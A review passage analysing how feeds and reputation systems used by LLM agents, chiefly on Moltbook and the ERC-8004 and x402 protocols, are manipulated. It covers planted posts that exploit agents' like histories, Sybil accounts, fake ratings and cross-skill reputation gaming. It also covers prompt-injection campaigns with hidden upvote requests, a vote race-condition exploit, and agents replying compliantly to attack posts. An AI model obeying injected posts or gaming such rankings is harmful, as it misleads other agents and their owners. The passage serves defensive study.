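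More capable models were not clearly safer. GPT-5.4 lasted 234 rounds, compared with 247 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, and 179 for Qwen 3.5 9B. The planted posts could also take over much of a feed without agents finding them unusually attractive. This happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which liked them about as often as ordinary posts, at 12–13%.

A higher *w* brought in the distant posts sooner. Basing the score on the last 10 or 20 likes instead of the last five delayed them slightly, because older likes continued to favour the earlier groups. Telling agents to look for novelty delayed the takeover and greatly reduced the number of planted posts that got in, while telling them to prefer familiar material had the opposite effect.

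The researchers saw a similar pattern with OpenClaw agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. They restarted each agent's session every round, so the agent had no memory of what it had liked. The drift came from the platform's record of the agent's likes, so clearing the agent's memory would not stop it.

The set-up favoured the attacker. Planted posts made up about 9% of the total, the attacker knew the agent's profile, and neither votes by others nor the age of a post affected the ranking. The stock of ordinary posts was fixed, and the software stopped showing posts the agent had already liked, so the best ordinary matches could run out. On a busy site, new posts would replace them. Xing and colleagues measured exposure and likes, so their results don't show whether agents would obey an instruction that arrived this way.

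### Whether agents have tastes to personalise for

Personalised feeds are useful only if members have stable preferences. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, looked for such preferences on Moltbook. They gave nine recommendation methods a nine-week record of where agents had posted and commented, then used each method to predict which communities an agent would enter for the first time in the tenth week. The table shows how much of this new activity some of the methods correctly predicted with ten suggestions per agent.

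| Basis for the suggestions | Share found |
|---|---|
| Communities that attract the same agents | 2.4% |
| The most popular communities | 2.3% |
| A learned profile of each agent's preferences | 1.5% |
| Similarity to the agent's own posts | 0.6% |
| The agent's description of itself | 0.1% |

Suggesting the most popular communities worked better than using a learned profile of each agent. Even for agents with at least 100 earlier posts and comments, the learned profiles identified only 0.2% of new activity, against 0.8% for the method based on shared membership, so a shortage of data doesn't fully explain their poor results. Giving more weight to communities where agents had earned more karma raised the popularity method's score from 2.3% to 5.3% but hardly changed the score of the learned profiles.

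All the methods missed most of what agents did. The descriptions were also a weak test of personality, since 37% of active agents had no description and half of the remaining descriptions were 33 characters or shorter. A more serious problem is that the records include where agents posted but not what Moltbook had shown them. Agents may enter popular communities because those communities fill the feed, whatever the agents prefer.

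On this evidence, a personalised feed would do little to sort posts usefully on Moltbook, and one based on likes would create the vulnerability that Xing and colleagues exploited. That could change if owners give their agents richer memories and more definite interests.

### Changing the order and the display

A platform can weaken the link between early votes and readers by adding noise to the ranking. Roytburg and Ippolito did this in a simulated version of Moltbook with 20 to 40 agents. For each agent, they drew a new random number for every post, multiplied it by a setting *T*, and added the result to the post's hot score. At *T* = 0, all agents saw posts in the same basic order, and at *T* = 20 the order was nearly random.

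Roytburg and Ippolito measured how often agents running one model commented on posts written by another. At *T* = 20, Qwen3-32B agents commented on posts by gpt-oss-20b agents 35% more often than expected by chance. The excess was 19% at *T* = 5 and disappeared at *T* = 0. Their explanation is that a shared order makes agents crowd onto the same posts, whereas noise lets them choose more by author and content. They tested agents, but they measured which writing attracted comments, not whether good posts did better.

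How much the noise disrupts sorting depends on *T*. If one post leads another by *d* points before noise is added, the chance that it still ranks higher is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)). For two posts of the same age, one with ten times the votes of the other, that chance is 88% at *T* = 0.5 but only 55% at *T* = 5. At the higher setting, votes have almost no effect on ranking, whether fake or genuine. Noise also occasionally places a malicious post with no votes near the top, though it reaches fewer agents this way than a popular one would under a shared ranking.

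A platform can hide vote counts and still use the votes to rank posts. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, counts alone made agents herd, so hiding them should help. Roytburg and Ippolito hid comment counts to discourage herding, but they did so in every run and so had no runs with visible counts for comparison. Hiding counts does little if agents mostly choose from the top of the list. Readers also lose a clue that is sometimes accurate.

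A platform could instead hide counts only at first. Cascade theory supports this, since early voters who can't see each other's choices provide independent evidence. No published study seems to have tested delayed counts on agents. Showing counts only after a fixed number of votes would be impractical on Moltbook, where the average post in the first 40 days got 2.4 upvotes and the median post got none. A delay of a few hours could be applied to any post, but most posts have lost their audience by then.

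Making votes lose their value faster would have cleared Moltbook's stuck feed. The table shows what a lower *D* does to the hot formula.

| *D* in seconds | Value of a tenfold lead | Value of 14 seed votes |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 (Reddit) | 12.5 hours | 14.3 hours |
| 11,250 | 3.1 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 800 (Roytburg and Ippolito) | 13 minutes | 15 minutes |

Good posts lose their places just as quickly as bad ones, and a very low *D* amounts to sorting by newest, which favours whoever posts most. Roytburg and Ippolito normally stopped a model's agents from posting when their share of all posts rose more than five percentage points above an equal share. When they removed this limit, GLM-4 agents wrote 74–83% of posts and drew comments because they posted so much. The researchers did not compare different values of *D*, so the evidence for faster decay comes only from the formula.

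Roytburg and Ippolito's simulation also dropped posts from an agent's list once the agent had commented on them. The same rule would have stopped Moltbook's agents from returning to the same threads week after week, with almost no loss of useful sorting. They didn't test its effect separately.

Finally, a platform can reserve places for posts that few agents have seen. According to *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015), posts on Hacker News, a technology forum for people, must instead pass a minimum score before they can enter the main ranking, and a few seed votes could be enough. Raykar (2026) explains in *How the Lobsters front page works* that the programming forum Lobsters gives certain types of post a starting bonus, regardless of how many people have seen them.

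*Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) comes closer. It simulates residents browsing proposals for public spending and adds 0.5 to the score of any proposal seen by fewer than half the average number of people. The simulation counts a proposal as seen even if the resident is neutral or rejects it. Moltbook could keep a similar count from the posts it sends to agents, without waiting for votes. But results from simulated residents may not apply to agents, and nobody appears to have tested reserved places with agents.

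Suppose 1,000 agents check in every half hour and the platform reserves three of the 15 places for little-seen posts. It can then show each of 10,000 new posts to about 14 agents a day. Every post gets a small audience that doesn't depend on seed votes, but a fifth of the posts agents read are ones few others have judged. Malicious posts also get about 14 readers each, so an attacker could still reach many agents by publishing many posts.

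## Fake accounts and manufactured reputation

Ranking by votes works only if different accounts represent different judges. In a Sybil attack, which John Douceur described in a 2002 paper, one operator runs many accounts that appear independent. The attack threatens any system that treats the number of accounts as evidence. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent controls accounts A, B, C and D, and uses A, B and C to report good experiences with D. Another agent that looks up D before doing business with it finds three favorable reports that all came from D's operator.

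If accounts take no effort to create, one person can easily cast a hundred votes, and a high total may reflect only that person's wish to inflate it. The average early post on Moltbook received only 2.4 upvotes, so an operator with a dozen accounts could outvote most genuine audiences. In the cascade model, two early votes can be enough to sway the honest voters who follow. Accounts also took almost no effort to create at launch. Wiz found no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, so a short program could have created millions.

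### Why a better formula is not enough

Giving more weight to votes from accounts that have received many votes themselves doesn't solve the problem of fake accounts. In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a broad class of reputation formulas, including this one, can't solve it. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) summarizes their result as showing that no symmetric reputation function can be Sybil-proof, or secure against manipulation by fake accounts. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of who endorses whom, not on which accounts they are. Upvote totals are symmetric, and so is the basic version of PageRank, the formula behind Google's early search rankings.

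Suppose a small forum has three honest members, Ana, Ben and Cleo. Ben and Cleo both endorse Ana, who has the top score. An attacker registers three accounts and has two of them endorse the third. The attacker's accounts now have the same pattern of endorsements as the honest members, so a symmetric formula must give his endorsed account the same score as Ana. On a larger forum he would need more accounts to copy the pattern, but that is little protection if accounts are free.

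A formula can escape this result if it treats some accounts differently from the start. Suppose Dana already trusts Ben, and her ratings count only endorsements that lead back to him. Ana gets a score because Ben endorses her. The attacker's account gets none, however many copies endorse it, unless he can get an endorsement from Ben or someone Ben trusts. The drawback is that Dana's ratings differ from everyone else's, and a member who trusts nobody yet has no ratings at all.

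### How many Moltbook accounts are independent

Wiz found that Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents had only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Fortune quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli describing the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

That average is consistent with a very uneven distribution of accounts among owners. If 100 owners had each registered 14,000 accounts, the other 16,900 would have had only about six each. Most accounts also seem to have been inactive. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei et al., 2026) found 27,269 agents that had posted or commented in a public archive of the site's first nine days. The ratio of 88 to 1 therefore doesn't mean that dozens of accounts in a typical thread shared an owner. Accounts that never posted or commented may still have voted, though.

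Zhang and colleagues looked for four signs that one operator was running several accounts:

- Identical text under different names. They found 4,300 duplicated posts, which together appeared 20,211 times.
- Matching hours. For each pair of agents, they counted the ten-minute windows in which both were active and divided by the number in which at least one was. The result was above 0.5 for 160 pairs, and the closest pair shared 61 of 64 windows.
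- Names that differ only in a number at the end. There were 301 such groups, the largest with 141 accounts.
- Replies to one's own posts, which 1,183 agents wrote.

They found at least one sign in 3,734 agents, or 13.7% of the total. Only 20 agents showed three or more.

Independent agents that run the same software could show some of these signs. They may use the same model and follow the same Moltbook instruction file, so they may write the same short comment. More than half of the comments in the archive (51.2%) were exact copies. If two strangers' agents have timers that fire in the same ten minutes, they will appear to act together for as long as both keep posting. An owner whose preferred name is taken may add a number to it. Replying to oneself involves only one account, and an agent that has no memory of its last visit might well do it. If the 1,183 agents that replied to themselves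 showed no other sign, excluding them would reduce the estimate from 13.7% to 9.4%.

In the largest operation in the study, agents posted the same command for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times under 136 names. One operator may have controlled them all, or many people may have wanted the token and posted the text required to create it. It is much more likely that one operator controlled the 141 accounts with numbered versions of the same name.

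The estimate could also be too low. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss operators who hide their coordination better, such as by varying names and posting times. It also can't detect accounts that only vote, because the archive doesn't record who cast each vote. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated agents, describes an attacker whose accounts upvote and comment on a post within minutes of each other to raise its rank. Moltbook could search its own records for such groups, but unrelated agents that use the same model and fetch the same hot feed may also vote alike at about the same time. Comparing suspicious groups with ownership records would help, but Zhang and colleagues report no such check, so their 13.7% is best treated as the share of agents worth investigating.

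### When ratings decide who gets paid

A false reputation on Moltbook mainly wins attention. Elsewhere, agents may use reputation to choose whom to pay. ERC-8004 is a protocol for letting agents do business with strangers. It stores lists of agents and their ratings on blockchains, which are public ledgers that anyone can read, and can write to for a small fee.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the protocol's launch to 13 May 2026. The data cover 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings. Few of the agents seem to be in use. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

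The protocol stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can get around this by using a new wallet. Reviewers don't have to show that they have ever used the agent. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, on a scale that ends at 100. To raise the average to a target *t*, an attacker must add

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

perfect ratings, rounded up. With four ratings averaging 80 and a target of 90, *k* is 4. A rating on Base costs about $0.0027, so the attack would cost about one cent. On each blockchain, the median agent needed only one perfect rating to reach 90. The protocol doesn't even enforce a maximum or minimum score, so one extreme rating could reduce the average of the most-rated agent, which had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, to zero.

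To find fake ratings, Xiong and colleagues traced who had first put money into each reviewer's wallet. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same wallet, then removed those reviewers' ratings and recalculated the scores.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with any flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
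| Rated agents with only flagged ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on agents that also had others | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

On Ethereum, agents with a valid registration and a service to offer were affected most. Of the 253 that had ratings, 205 (81%) had at least one flagged rating. Of these, 61 had only flagged ratings. For the other 144, the flagged ratings had raised the score by a median of 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues conclude that attackers were inflating the ratings of the agents that customers were most likely to choose.

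The 81% figure is weaker evidence for this than the score inflation. An agent counts as affected if it has even one flagged rating, so agents that attract more ratings of any kind are more likely to be counted. That would not explain why the flagged ratings were so much higher than the rest. But flagged ratings did not raise the median score of comparable agents on the other two blockchains, where much of the activity looks like automated rating of large numbers of agents regardless of quality.

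A shared source of money is also imperfect evidence of a shared operator. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay customers from a common wallet, so strangers who use the same exchange could end up in one group. The method can miss fakes as well, because it leaves out wallets that got their first money through a smart contract (a program on the blockchain). In a separate analysis, the researchers found 80 such wallets with one operator. Each gave ten agents a perfect score, and all but one of the wallets then stopped making transactions. This behaviour is strong evidence of large-scale faking, even if the exact percentages are uncertain.

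The study doesn't show that anyone lost money because of a false rating. The sums are small so far. Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70, which is still 259 times the cost of a rating.

### Earning trust in one skill and using it in another

An attacker can also build a misleading reputation from genuine results. Xia and Wang studied systems that send each task to the agent with the best record in the relevant skill. Many agents have little or no record in a given skill, so such a system may borrow evidence from a related one. For an agent with experience in note-taking and phone tasks, the estimate of its phone ability would be

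(*n*ₚ*s*ₚ + *βn*ₙ*s*ₙ)/(*n*ₚ + *βn*ₙ)

Here *n*ₚ is the number of phone tasks it has attempted and *s*ₚ is its average score on them, and *n*ₙ and *s*ₙ are the same for note-taking. The weight *β* sets how much the note-taking record counts.

If the agent has never attempted a phone task, *n*ₚ is zero and the formula reduces to *s*ₙ for any nonzero *β*. A single perfect note-taking result therefore gives the agent a perfect phone rating. Making *β* smaller doesn't help unless it is zero, and neither does limiting how many easy tasks an agent can do.

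Xia and Wang tested this with published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. They added an invented agent with a perfect record in note-taking and no ability or experience in phone tasks. When *β* was 0.1, the system sent phone tasks to this agent. The gap in ability between the chosen agent and the best available one rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

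The only effective defence found was to borrow no evidence from related skills for an agent that had never attempted the skill being judged. An attacker can get around this by deliberately failing one phone task, but it then needs 64 perfect note-taking results to win phone tasks again, which bring its estimate under the formula to 6.4/7.4, or 0.86. After two failures, even 64 perfect results were not enough. The defence also denies good agents credit for related skills when they are new to a task, which is when borrowed evidence would help them most.

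Moltbook's karma combines the votes on everything an account has posted into one total. An account can collect votes by posting jokes and then recommend software with the karma those votes earned.

### Checking owners and charging for accounts

A platform can make fake accounts less valuable by counting owners rather than accounts. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each person at most one basic credential and tying every agent to the person responsible for it. If Moltbook then allowed one vote per owner, an operator's 14 seed votes would count as one. Moltbook's existing check is weaker because owners claim agents through posts on X and can claim many. A fake owner may therefore cost little more than a fake X account.

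Stronger checks usually rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, and Reid and colleagues warn that these are hard to scale. No widely trusted organisation issues identities for agents, and people who host their own agents don't have to adopt any standard. Even a perfect owner check would fail if other people's agents upvoted a post because of an injected instruction, since their accounts have real and separate owners.

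One operator can use a single model to pass Moltbook's arithmetic puzzle for a thousand accounts, so passing it is not evidence that the accounts are independent. *When Agents Talk* reports that people also bypassed the site's agent verification to run high-volume spam and prompt injection campaigns.

Charging for accounts makes an attack more expensive, but a one-off fee covers many votes. A $1 account that votes on 1,000 posts costs a tenth of a cent per vote. A higher fee would deter more attackers, but also honest owners who want to try the site. For ratings, Xiong and colleagues suggest a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. They say the cost of changing a score should grow with the value at stake.

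They also recommend replacing the average with a median and limiting the influence of each group of wallets funded from the same source. A median prevents one extreme rating from deciding the score. But an attacker who supplies more than half of the ratings can still control the score, and rated agents averaged only two to seven ratings, depending on the blockchain.

Requiring proof of payment would help only if someone checked it. ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach proof of payment, but the protocol does not verify it. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the ratings that claimed a payment and the same share of ratings with no evidence of interaction. Even a real payment may not be enough, since an operator can pay its own agent from another wallet and lose only the transaction fee.

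### Counting only paths from trusted parties

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rating system that makes such circular payments nearly useless. Each buyer's ratings start from the services that buyer has already paid, much as Dana's started from Ben.

Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service $4. Another customer has paid $8 to the same service and $8 to a search service that the buyer has never used. These payments link the buyer to the search service through the translation service and the other customer. Each link can carry trust up to the amount paid. The buyer's $4 payment limits the whole path to 4, so the search service scores 4 for this buyer.

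The version that performed best overall multiplies the capacity of the buyer's link by the number of customers who connect the two services. If a second customer has paid each service $1, the capacity and the score both rise to 8.

An attacker can invent customers who pay his own service, and he keeps their money. But those customers must also pay the translation service to create a path from the buyer, and he doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's score can't exceed the total his fake customers pay to outside services, however many fake customers he creates.

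The researchers work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used for most of the payments they studied. Their data cover 66 million payments made through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services, over the 157 days to 26 August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

The researchers tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later paid an established service for the first time. *Anduin* ranked the buyer's chosen service first in 22.8% of cases, compared with 23.2% for a standard method that counts the customers two services share. The researchers then calculated the cheapest way for an attacker to promote a fake service under each method.

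| Attacker's goal | Shared customers | *Anduin* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place for the largest buyer | $1.86 | $291 | 156 |
| First place for the 79 largest buyers | $53 | $5,490 | 104 |
| First place for all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 | 23 |
| Top 25 for all 813 buyers | $50 | $554 | 11 |

The paper's claim that *Anduin* is about 23 times harder to manipulate applies to an attack that takes first place for all 813 buyers, which would cost 20% of what those buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. Targeting only the largest buyer would cost 2.3% of that buyer's spending, so it could still be profitable.

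The guarantee assumes that the attacker controls none of the services the buyer already uses. An attacker could break this assumption by first running a cheap, useful service, because fake customers' payments to that service would return to the attacker. The test measured whether *Anduin* predicted the buyers' next choice, not whether they were satisfied with it.

This approach would be harder to use on Moltbook. Agents there could count only votes from accounts they already trust, but they have few lasting relationships to start from. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4.1% of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions. It is also much easier to get a comment from an agent than a payment. If one reply were enough to create a trusted link, an attacker could get links by posting things that agents tend to answer.

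### Newcomers, privacy and concentrated influence

All these defences make life harder for honest newcomers. An agent can drop a bad record by registering again, which is known as whitewashing. A platform therefore can't trust new accounts much more than bad ones, or the owners of bad accounts will start over. In *Anduin*, a buyer with no payment history gets no ratings, and a new service has no score until someone with a connection to the buyer pays for it. Strict limits on new accounts would affect few honest owners on Moltbook, because few new agents now join, but they would do more harm in a growing market.

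Tying agents to people also reduces privacy. Someone who runs one agent for work and another to discuss an illness may not want others to know that the two agents have the same owner. A platform could keep the link secret and use it only to count votes, but it would still have to store the link, and Moltbook's database has exposed email addresses once. Payment-based ratings avoid identity documents but depend on detailed public records of who paid whom.

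Finally, systems that rely on established trust can give established members more influence. Reid and colleagues describe a loop they call reputation capture, in which agents with a good reputation attract more business, and so more ratings, regardless of their quality. Payment-based ratings give more weight to customers who spend more, and in the *Anduin* test the 79 largest buyers accounted for 91% of the spending. Owner verification gives power to the credential issuer, which on Moltbook would be Meta, because an agent without a credential may have no vote.

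## Whether malicious posts rose on Moltbook

An attacker with a few accounts could push a harmful post up Moltbook's feed. The main evidence that harmful posts did rise there is a claim by Zhang and colleagues that attack posts drew six times the engagement of ordinary ones. Testing this claim requires knowing how many attack posts there were and what their scores meant, but the published figures are inconsistent on both.

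### How many posts were harmful

Riegler and Gautam (2026), who run a public archive of Moltbook posts, gave the earliest count in *Risk Assessment Report*. Zhang and colleagues used posts from the same archive covering a longer period. *When Agents Talk* and Zerhoudi and colleagues each used their own collection.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Material | Method | Check by people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
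| Riegler and Gautam | 28–31 January | 19,802 posts | Text patterns | None described | 506 posts (2.6%) with prompt injections |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 137,485 posts, 345,580 comments | Text patterns | None described | 15,915 attacks, about 4% of content |
| *When Agents Talk* | 28 January–13 February | 228,684 posts | Language model | About 400 posts, plus an expert review of posts flagged as malicious | 18.28% harmful, 1.48% malicious |
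| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 394,221 posts, 2,100,589 comments | Similarity to 44,376 labelled posts | Two experts labelled the examples | 27.6% harmful, 7.2% malicious |

The two high figures cover much more than attacks. *When Agents Talk* labels about 70% of its harmful posts "manipulative", which includes flattery, appeals to fear and hostility to humans. It warns that the classifier may apply this label too broadly, and reviewers disagreed with the classifier most often here. Only 3,378 posts were explicitly malicious, and many of those were not injections. The largest group of malicious posts, about 6%, advertised trading signals and came from two accounts.

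Zerhoudi and colleagues used nearly the same categories but found almost five times the share of malicious content. They included comments, and no expert reviewed what their method flagged. The method labelled 48% of content about economics as malicious, which may reflect the large amount of cryptocurrency spam on the site more than attacks on agents.

The low figures differ partly because the studies classified attacks differently. Zhang and colleagues classed only 3.7% of the attacks they found, or roughly 590 items, as prompt injection. They classed another 61.5% as "API injection", meaning text that contains commands for a site's programming interface. Riegler and Gautam counted posts with such commands as prompt injections. Together, the two categories make up about 2.1% of all posts and comments in the longer archive, close to the 2.6% of posts in the shorter one.

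Text patterns also don't reliably distinguish an attack from a discussion of one. In a separate scan of the same material, Zhang and colleagues found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, nearly nine times their count of prompt injections. A post that quotes an attack to warn readers could match the patterns used for either count.

The total also depends on timing, because a single operator can change it in minutes. *When Agents Talk* describes two accounts, probably run by one person, that on 31 January published 1,884 posts containing a hidden request for upvotes and follows, more than a thousand of them in one minute. Riegler and Gautam had fewer than half of the site's posts from those days, and a sample that included the whole campaign would have shown several times as many injections. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks rose to about 20% of content on the second day before settling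 near 4%.

Most of that campaign seems to be missing from the 3,378 malicious posts in *When Agents Talk*. Its 1,884 near-identical posts would have made up more than half of the malicious total, but the largest group of similar malicious posts made up only 6% of it. Unless the researchers removed duplicates before grouping, the classifier must have put most of the campaign under another label. Adding the whole campaign to the malicious total would raise the malicious share of posts from 1.5% to 2.3%.

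A reasonable estimate is therefore that about 2% of posts in the first weeks were malicious. An agent that read the maximum of 720 posts a day would see about 14 of them. If they were spread evenly, about a quarter of its 15-post batches would contain at least one.

### The sixfold claim

Zhang and colleagues report a mean score of 309.3 for attack posts and 51.3 for all other posts. They also report that the four highest-scoring posts on the site were all social engineering, and conclude that Moltbook's ranking system "actively amplifies adversarial content". Those four posts scored 730,718, 730,708, 719,000 and 585,886, a total of about 2.77 million points. Outliers that large may make the mean a poor guide to how typical posts scored.

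The paper doesn't give the number of attack posts, but its other averages reveal it. Of the 137,485 posts, 76,359 mentioned cryptocurrency and had a mean score of 34.3. The other 61,126 had a mean of 96.3. Together they had about 8.51 million points, or 61.9 per post. If *a* is the share of attack posts, then

309.3*a* + 51.3(1 − *a*) = 61.9

which makes *a* about 4.1%, or 5,630 posts. A different split in the paper, between safety-related and other posts, gives almost the same overall mean, so the calculation doesn't depend on one odd figure.

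The 5,630 attack posts averaged 309.3 points, or about 1.74 million in total. The top four posts had 2.77 million points combined, and even the lowest three of them together had more than 1.74 million. At most two of the four can therefore have been counted as attacks in the comparison. The others must have been in the "normal" group, although the paper lists all four as social engineering.

The next table removes the four posts from whichever group they were in and recalculates both means.

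| Top posts counted as attacks | Attack mean without them | Other mean without them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50–78 | 40–41 | 1.2–1.9 |
| One | 180–205 | 35–36 | 5.0–5.9 |
| None | 309 | 30 | 10 |

The sixfold gap could almost disappear or grow to tenfold, depending on which of the four posts, out of 137,485, a set of text patterns put in the attack group. Without the labels for individual posts, there is no way to choose between the rows.

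Even the last row wouldn't show that attack posts generally did well, because there were other outliers. On 31 January, Riegler and Gautam recorded a post with 315,446 points and a token launch with 100,397. A few posts like these could account for much of the attack group's total. The paper doesn't report medians, which would show how a typical attack post compared with a typical ordinary one.

Attack posts also averaged more comments, 8.0 against 3.8. One post that the paper gives as an example of prompt injection had 9,941 comments, about 22% of all comments on attack posts. Without that post, attack posts averaged 6.2.

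A study with better-checked labels found a much smaller difference. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) used a language model to find propaganda among 673,127 posts, and two experts independently labelled a sample of 800. The model's labels matched the experts' about as well as the experts' labels matched each other. Propaganda posts averaged 7.8 comments, compared with 7.0 for other posts. Political propaganda made up 1% of posts, and 69% of the comments under it were neither political nor propaganda. Propaganda resembles the "liberation" rhetoric in some of the site's highest-scoring posts, though it isn't the same as an attack on agents.

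### Votes that one agent could cast many times

The post with 9,941 comments, "The Scoreboard is Fake", described a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included code for exploiting it.

The reported flaw was a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of requests. Before accepting an upvote, a site should check that the agent hasn't already voted. If several requests from one agent arrive together, the site may check them all before recording the first vote. Each request then passes the check and adds a point. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing the flaw or tracing any particular score to it.

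The highest scores are hard to explain without cheating, though. Even if all 27,269 agents active during the nine days of the archive had each upvoted the top post once, it would have had less than 4% of its points. Registered accounts that never wrote anything may have voted too, and the exposed database might have let an outsider change scores directly.

Other details support the same conclusion. The top two scores differ by only ten points. The top post had 714 points for each comment, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues later found that posts across the site received about one upvote for every two comments. Three of the four authors were also among the four most active accounts in the archive. Each had written 19,000 to 26,000 comments in nine days, more than one a minute around the clock.

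These scores seem to be missing from the later dataset that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, which covers the same days plus another month. Its most upvoted post has 7,858 upvotes, and its 1.3 million posts have 3.16 million in total. That is well under half of the points in the earlier archive, which has about a tenth as many posts.

The most likely explanation is that Moltbook removed the false votes. Two of the early studies seem to include the same post, a manifesto titled "TOTAL PURGE" by an account called "evil". Riegler and Gautam recorded 65,306 points for it by 31 January. In Zhang and colleagues' data, which run to 5 February, a post with the same title and author has 190 points and 2,966 comments. If it is the same post, it lost 99.7% of its score within days. The archive may have saved the four top posts before Moltbook corrected their scores.

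None of these papers reports a correction, so this remains an inference. Moltbook may instead have deleted the top posts, or the later crawler may have missed them. Looking up the four posts in the public dataset from Zerhoudi and colleagues would probably settle it.

The correction may not have extended to karma. The account with the most karma in the later dataset had 235,000 but had written only four posts. Even if each had matched the highest score in the dataset, together they would have earned about 31,000 upvotes. The rest probably didn't come from comments, since 97.3% of comments got no upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that such karma didn't come from participation. It may have come from votes that Moltbook later removed from posts but not from accounts' karma totals, which would have left those accounts with false reputations.

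### What the remaining votes measured

Most posts gave the ranking rule very little to work with, since 53.9% had no upvotes in the first 40 days.

The votes that agents did cast went to very few accounts. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.992 (the maximum is 1) for upvotes per account up to 8 February. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes. Posting was much less concentrated, with a coefficient of 0.601.

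Price and colleagues cover a period that includes the inflated scores, which reached 886,840, so the concentration figure of 0.992 is partly a result of false votes. Removing the top 16 accounts lowers it to 0.837. The later dataset has no such scores, but its figure for accounts is still at least 0.90, so false votes alone don't explain the extreme concentration.

The number of comments on a post was also a poor guide to its approval. De Marzo and colleagues found that posts with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit the two rise roughly in proportion. Zerhoudi and colleagues give an extreme example, a post with two upvotes for which Moltbook reported 99,463 comments. They attribute the mismatch to the site's instruction file, which made commenting part of the heartbeat routine but didn't make upvoting an explicit step until about 1 March.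 After that, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell slightly. A low score could therefore just mean that most readers had no instruction to vote.

### Why bad posts did not sink

Agents almost never downvoted anything. Downvotes equalled 0.6% of upvotes in the first 40 days, and they remained rare later. De Marzo and colleagues found that downvotes made up 0.31% of 13.5 million votes up to October, and that 1.3% of posts with comments had received a downvote. The share of downvotes was no higher in large discussions than in small ones, so a bigger audience did not bring more scrutiny.

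Without downvotes, readers who recognise an attack cannot lower its score. Suppose 1,000 agents read a malicious post, 100 like it and 400 recognise it as an attack. If the 400 don't vote, the post has a score of 100. Under the hot formula with Reddit's settings, it then ranks level with a post that has no votes and was made 25 hours later. If the 400 downvote it, its score is −300, and it ranks below every new post that has no votes.

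On a site with only upvotes, a bad post can still fall in the ranking if agents upvote other posts above it. This requires agents to upvote good posts reliably, and more than half of all posts on Moltbook got no upvotes. Otherwise a bad post falls only as it ages, and for weeks the site's hot feed did not take age into account.

People use downvotes to hold posts back. In the Reddit experiment reported in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, a single random downvote significantly reduced a post's average final score. Moltbook also had a downvote button, but the agents hardly used it.

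Agents also rarely downvoted persistent offenders. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the ten accounts that produced the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, a ratio of 368 to 1, compared with about 190 to 1 for the average account. One of the ten, whose output was 99% harmful, received 165 of the downvotes, so agents did sometimes react to an extreme case. The other nine received 53 between them.

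*We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, by Spinner and Illingworth, describes a post whose author predicted it would reach first place and apologised for tricking agents into upvoting it. The post had 26,729 upvotes and 124 downvotes. That total is almost as large as the number of agents that wrote anything on the site in its first nine days, so repeated votes could explain it just as well as agents obeying a post written to get votes.

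### How agents replied to attacks

Agents were more willing to object in writing. Zhang and colleagues sorted the replies to attack posts and found that 70.6% were neutral, 17.0% discussed the content as an idea, 7.5% warned about or reported it, and 4.9% were compliant. The researchers argue that agents treated attacks as interesting philosophy because they didn't recognise the danger. That may be true of some replies, but an agent can discuss a manifesto about AI freedom without being persuaded by it.

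The 4.9% is the share of commenting agents whose replies sounded compliant, so it does not measure how many agents complied. An agent can write "done" without doing anything, and agents that never commented, which the figure leaves out, may have carried out a command silently. One post in the archive came closer to testing compliance by hiding a harmless request to reply with a code word, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many agents did so.

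Warnings were too rare to protect most readers. Attack posts had an average of eight comments, and 7.5% of those comments were warnings, or about 0.6 per post. If agents had spread the warnings at random, more than half of the attack posts would have had none. The true share was probably higher because a few long threads had many of the comments.

A warning in the comments also did little to change a post's position, because it left the post's score unchanged. Agents hardly ever upvoted comments, so the warning was unlikely to rise above the rest of the thread. An agent that fetched only a list of posts wouldn't have seen it.

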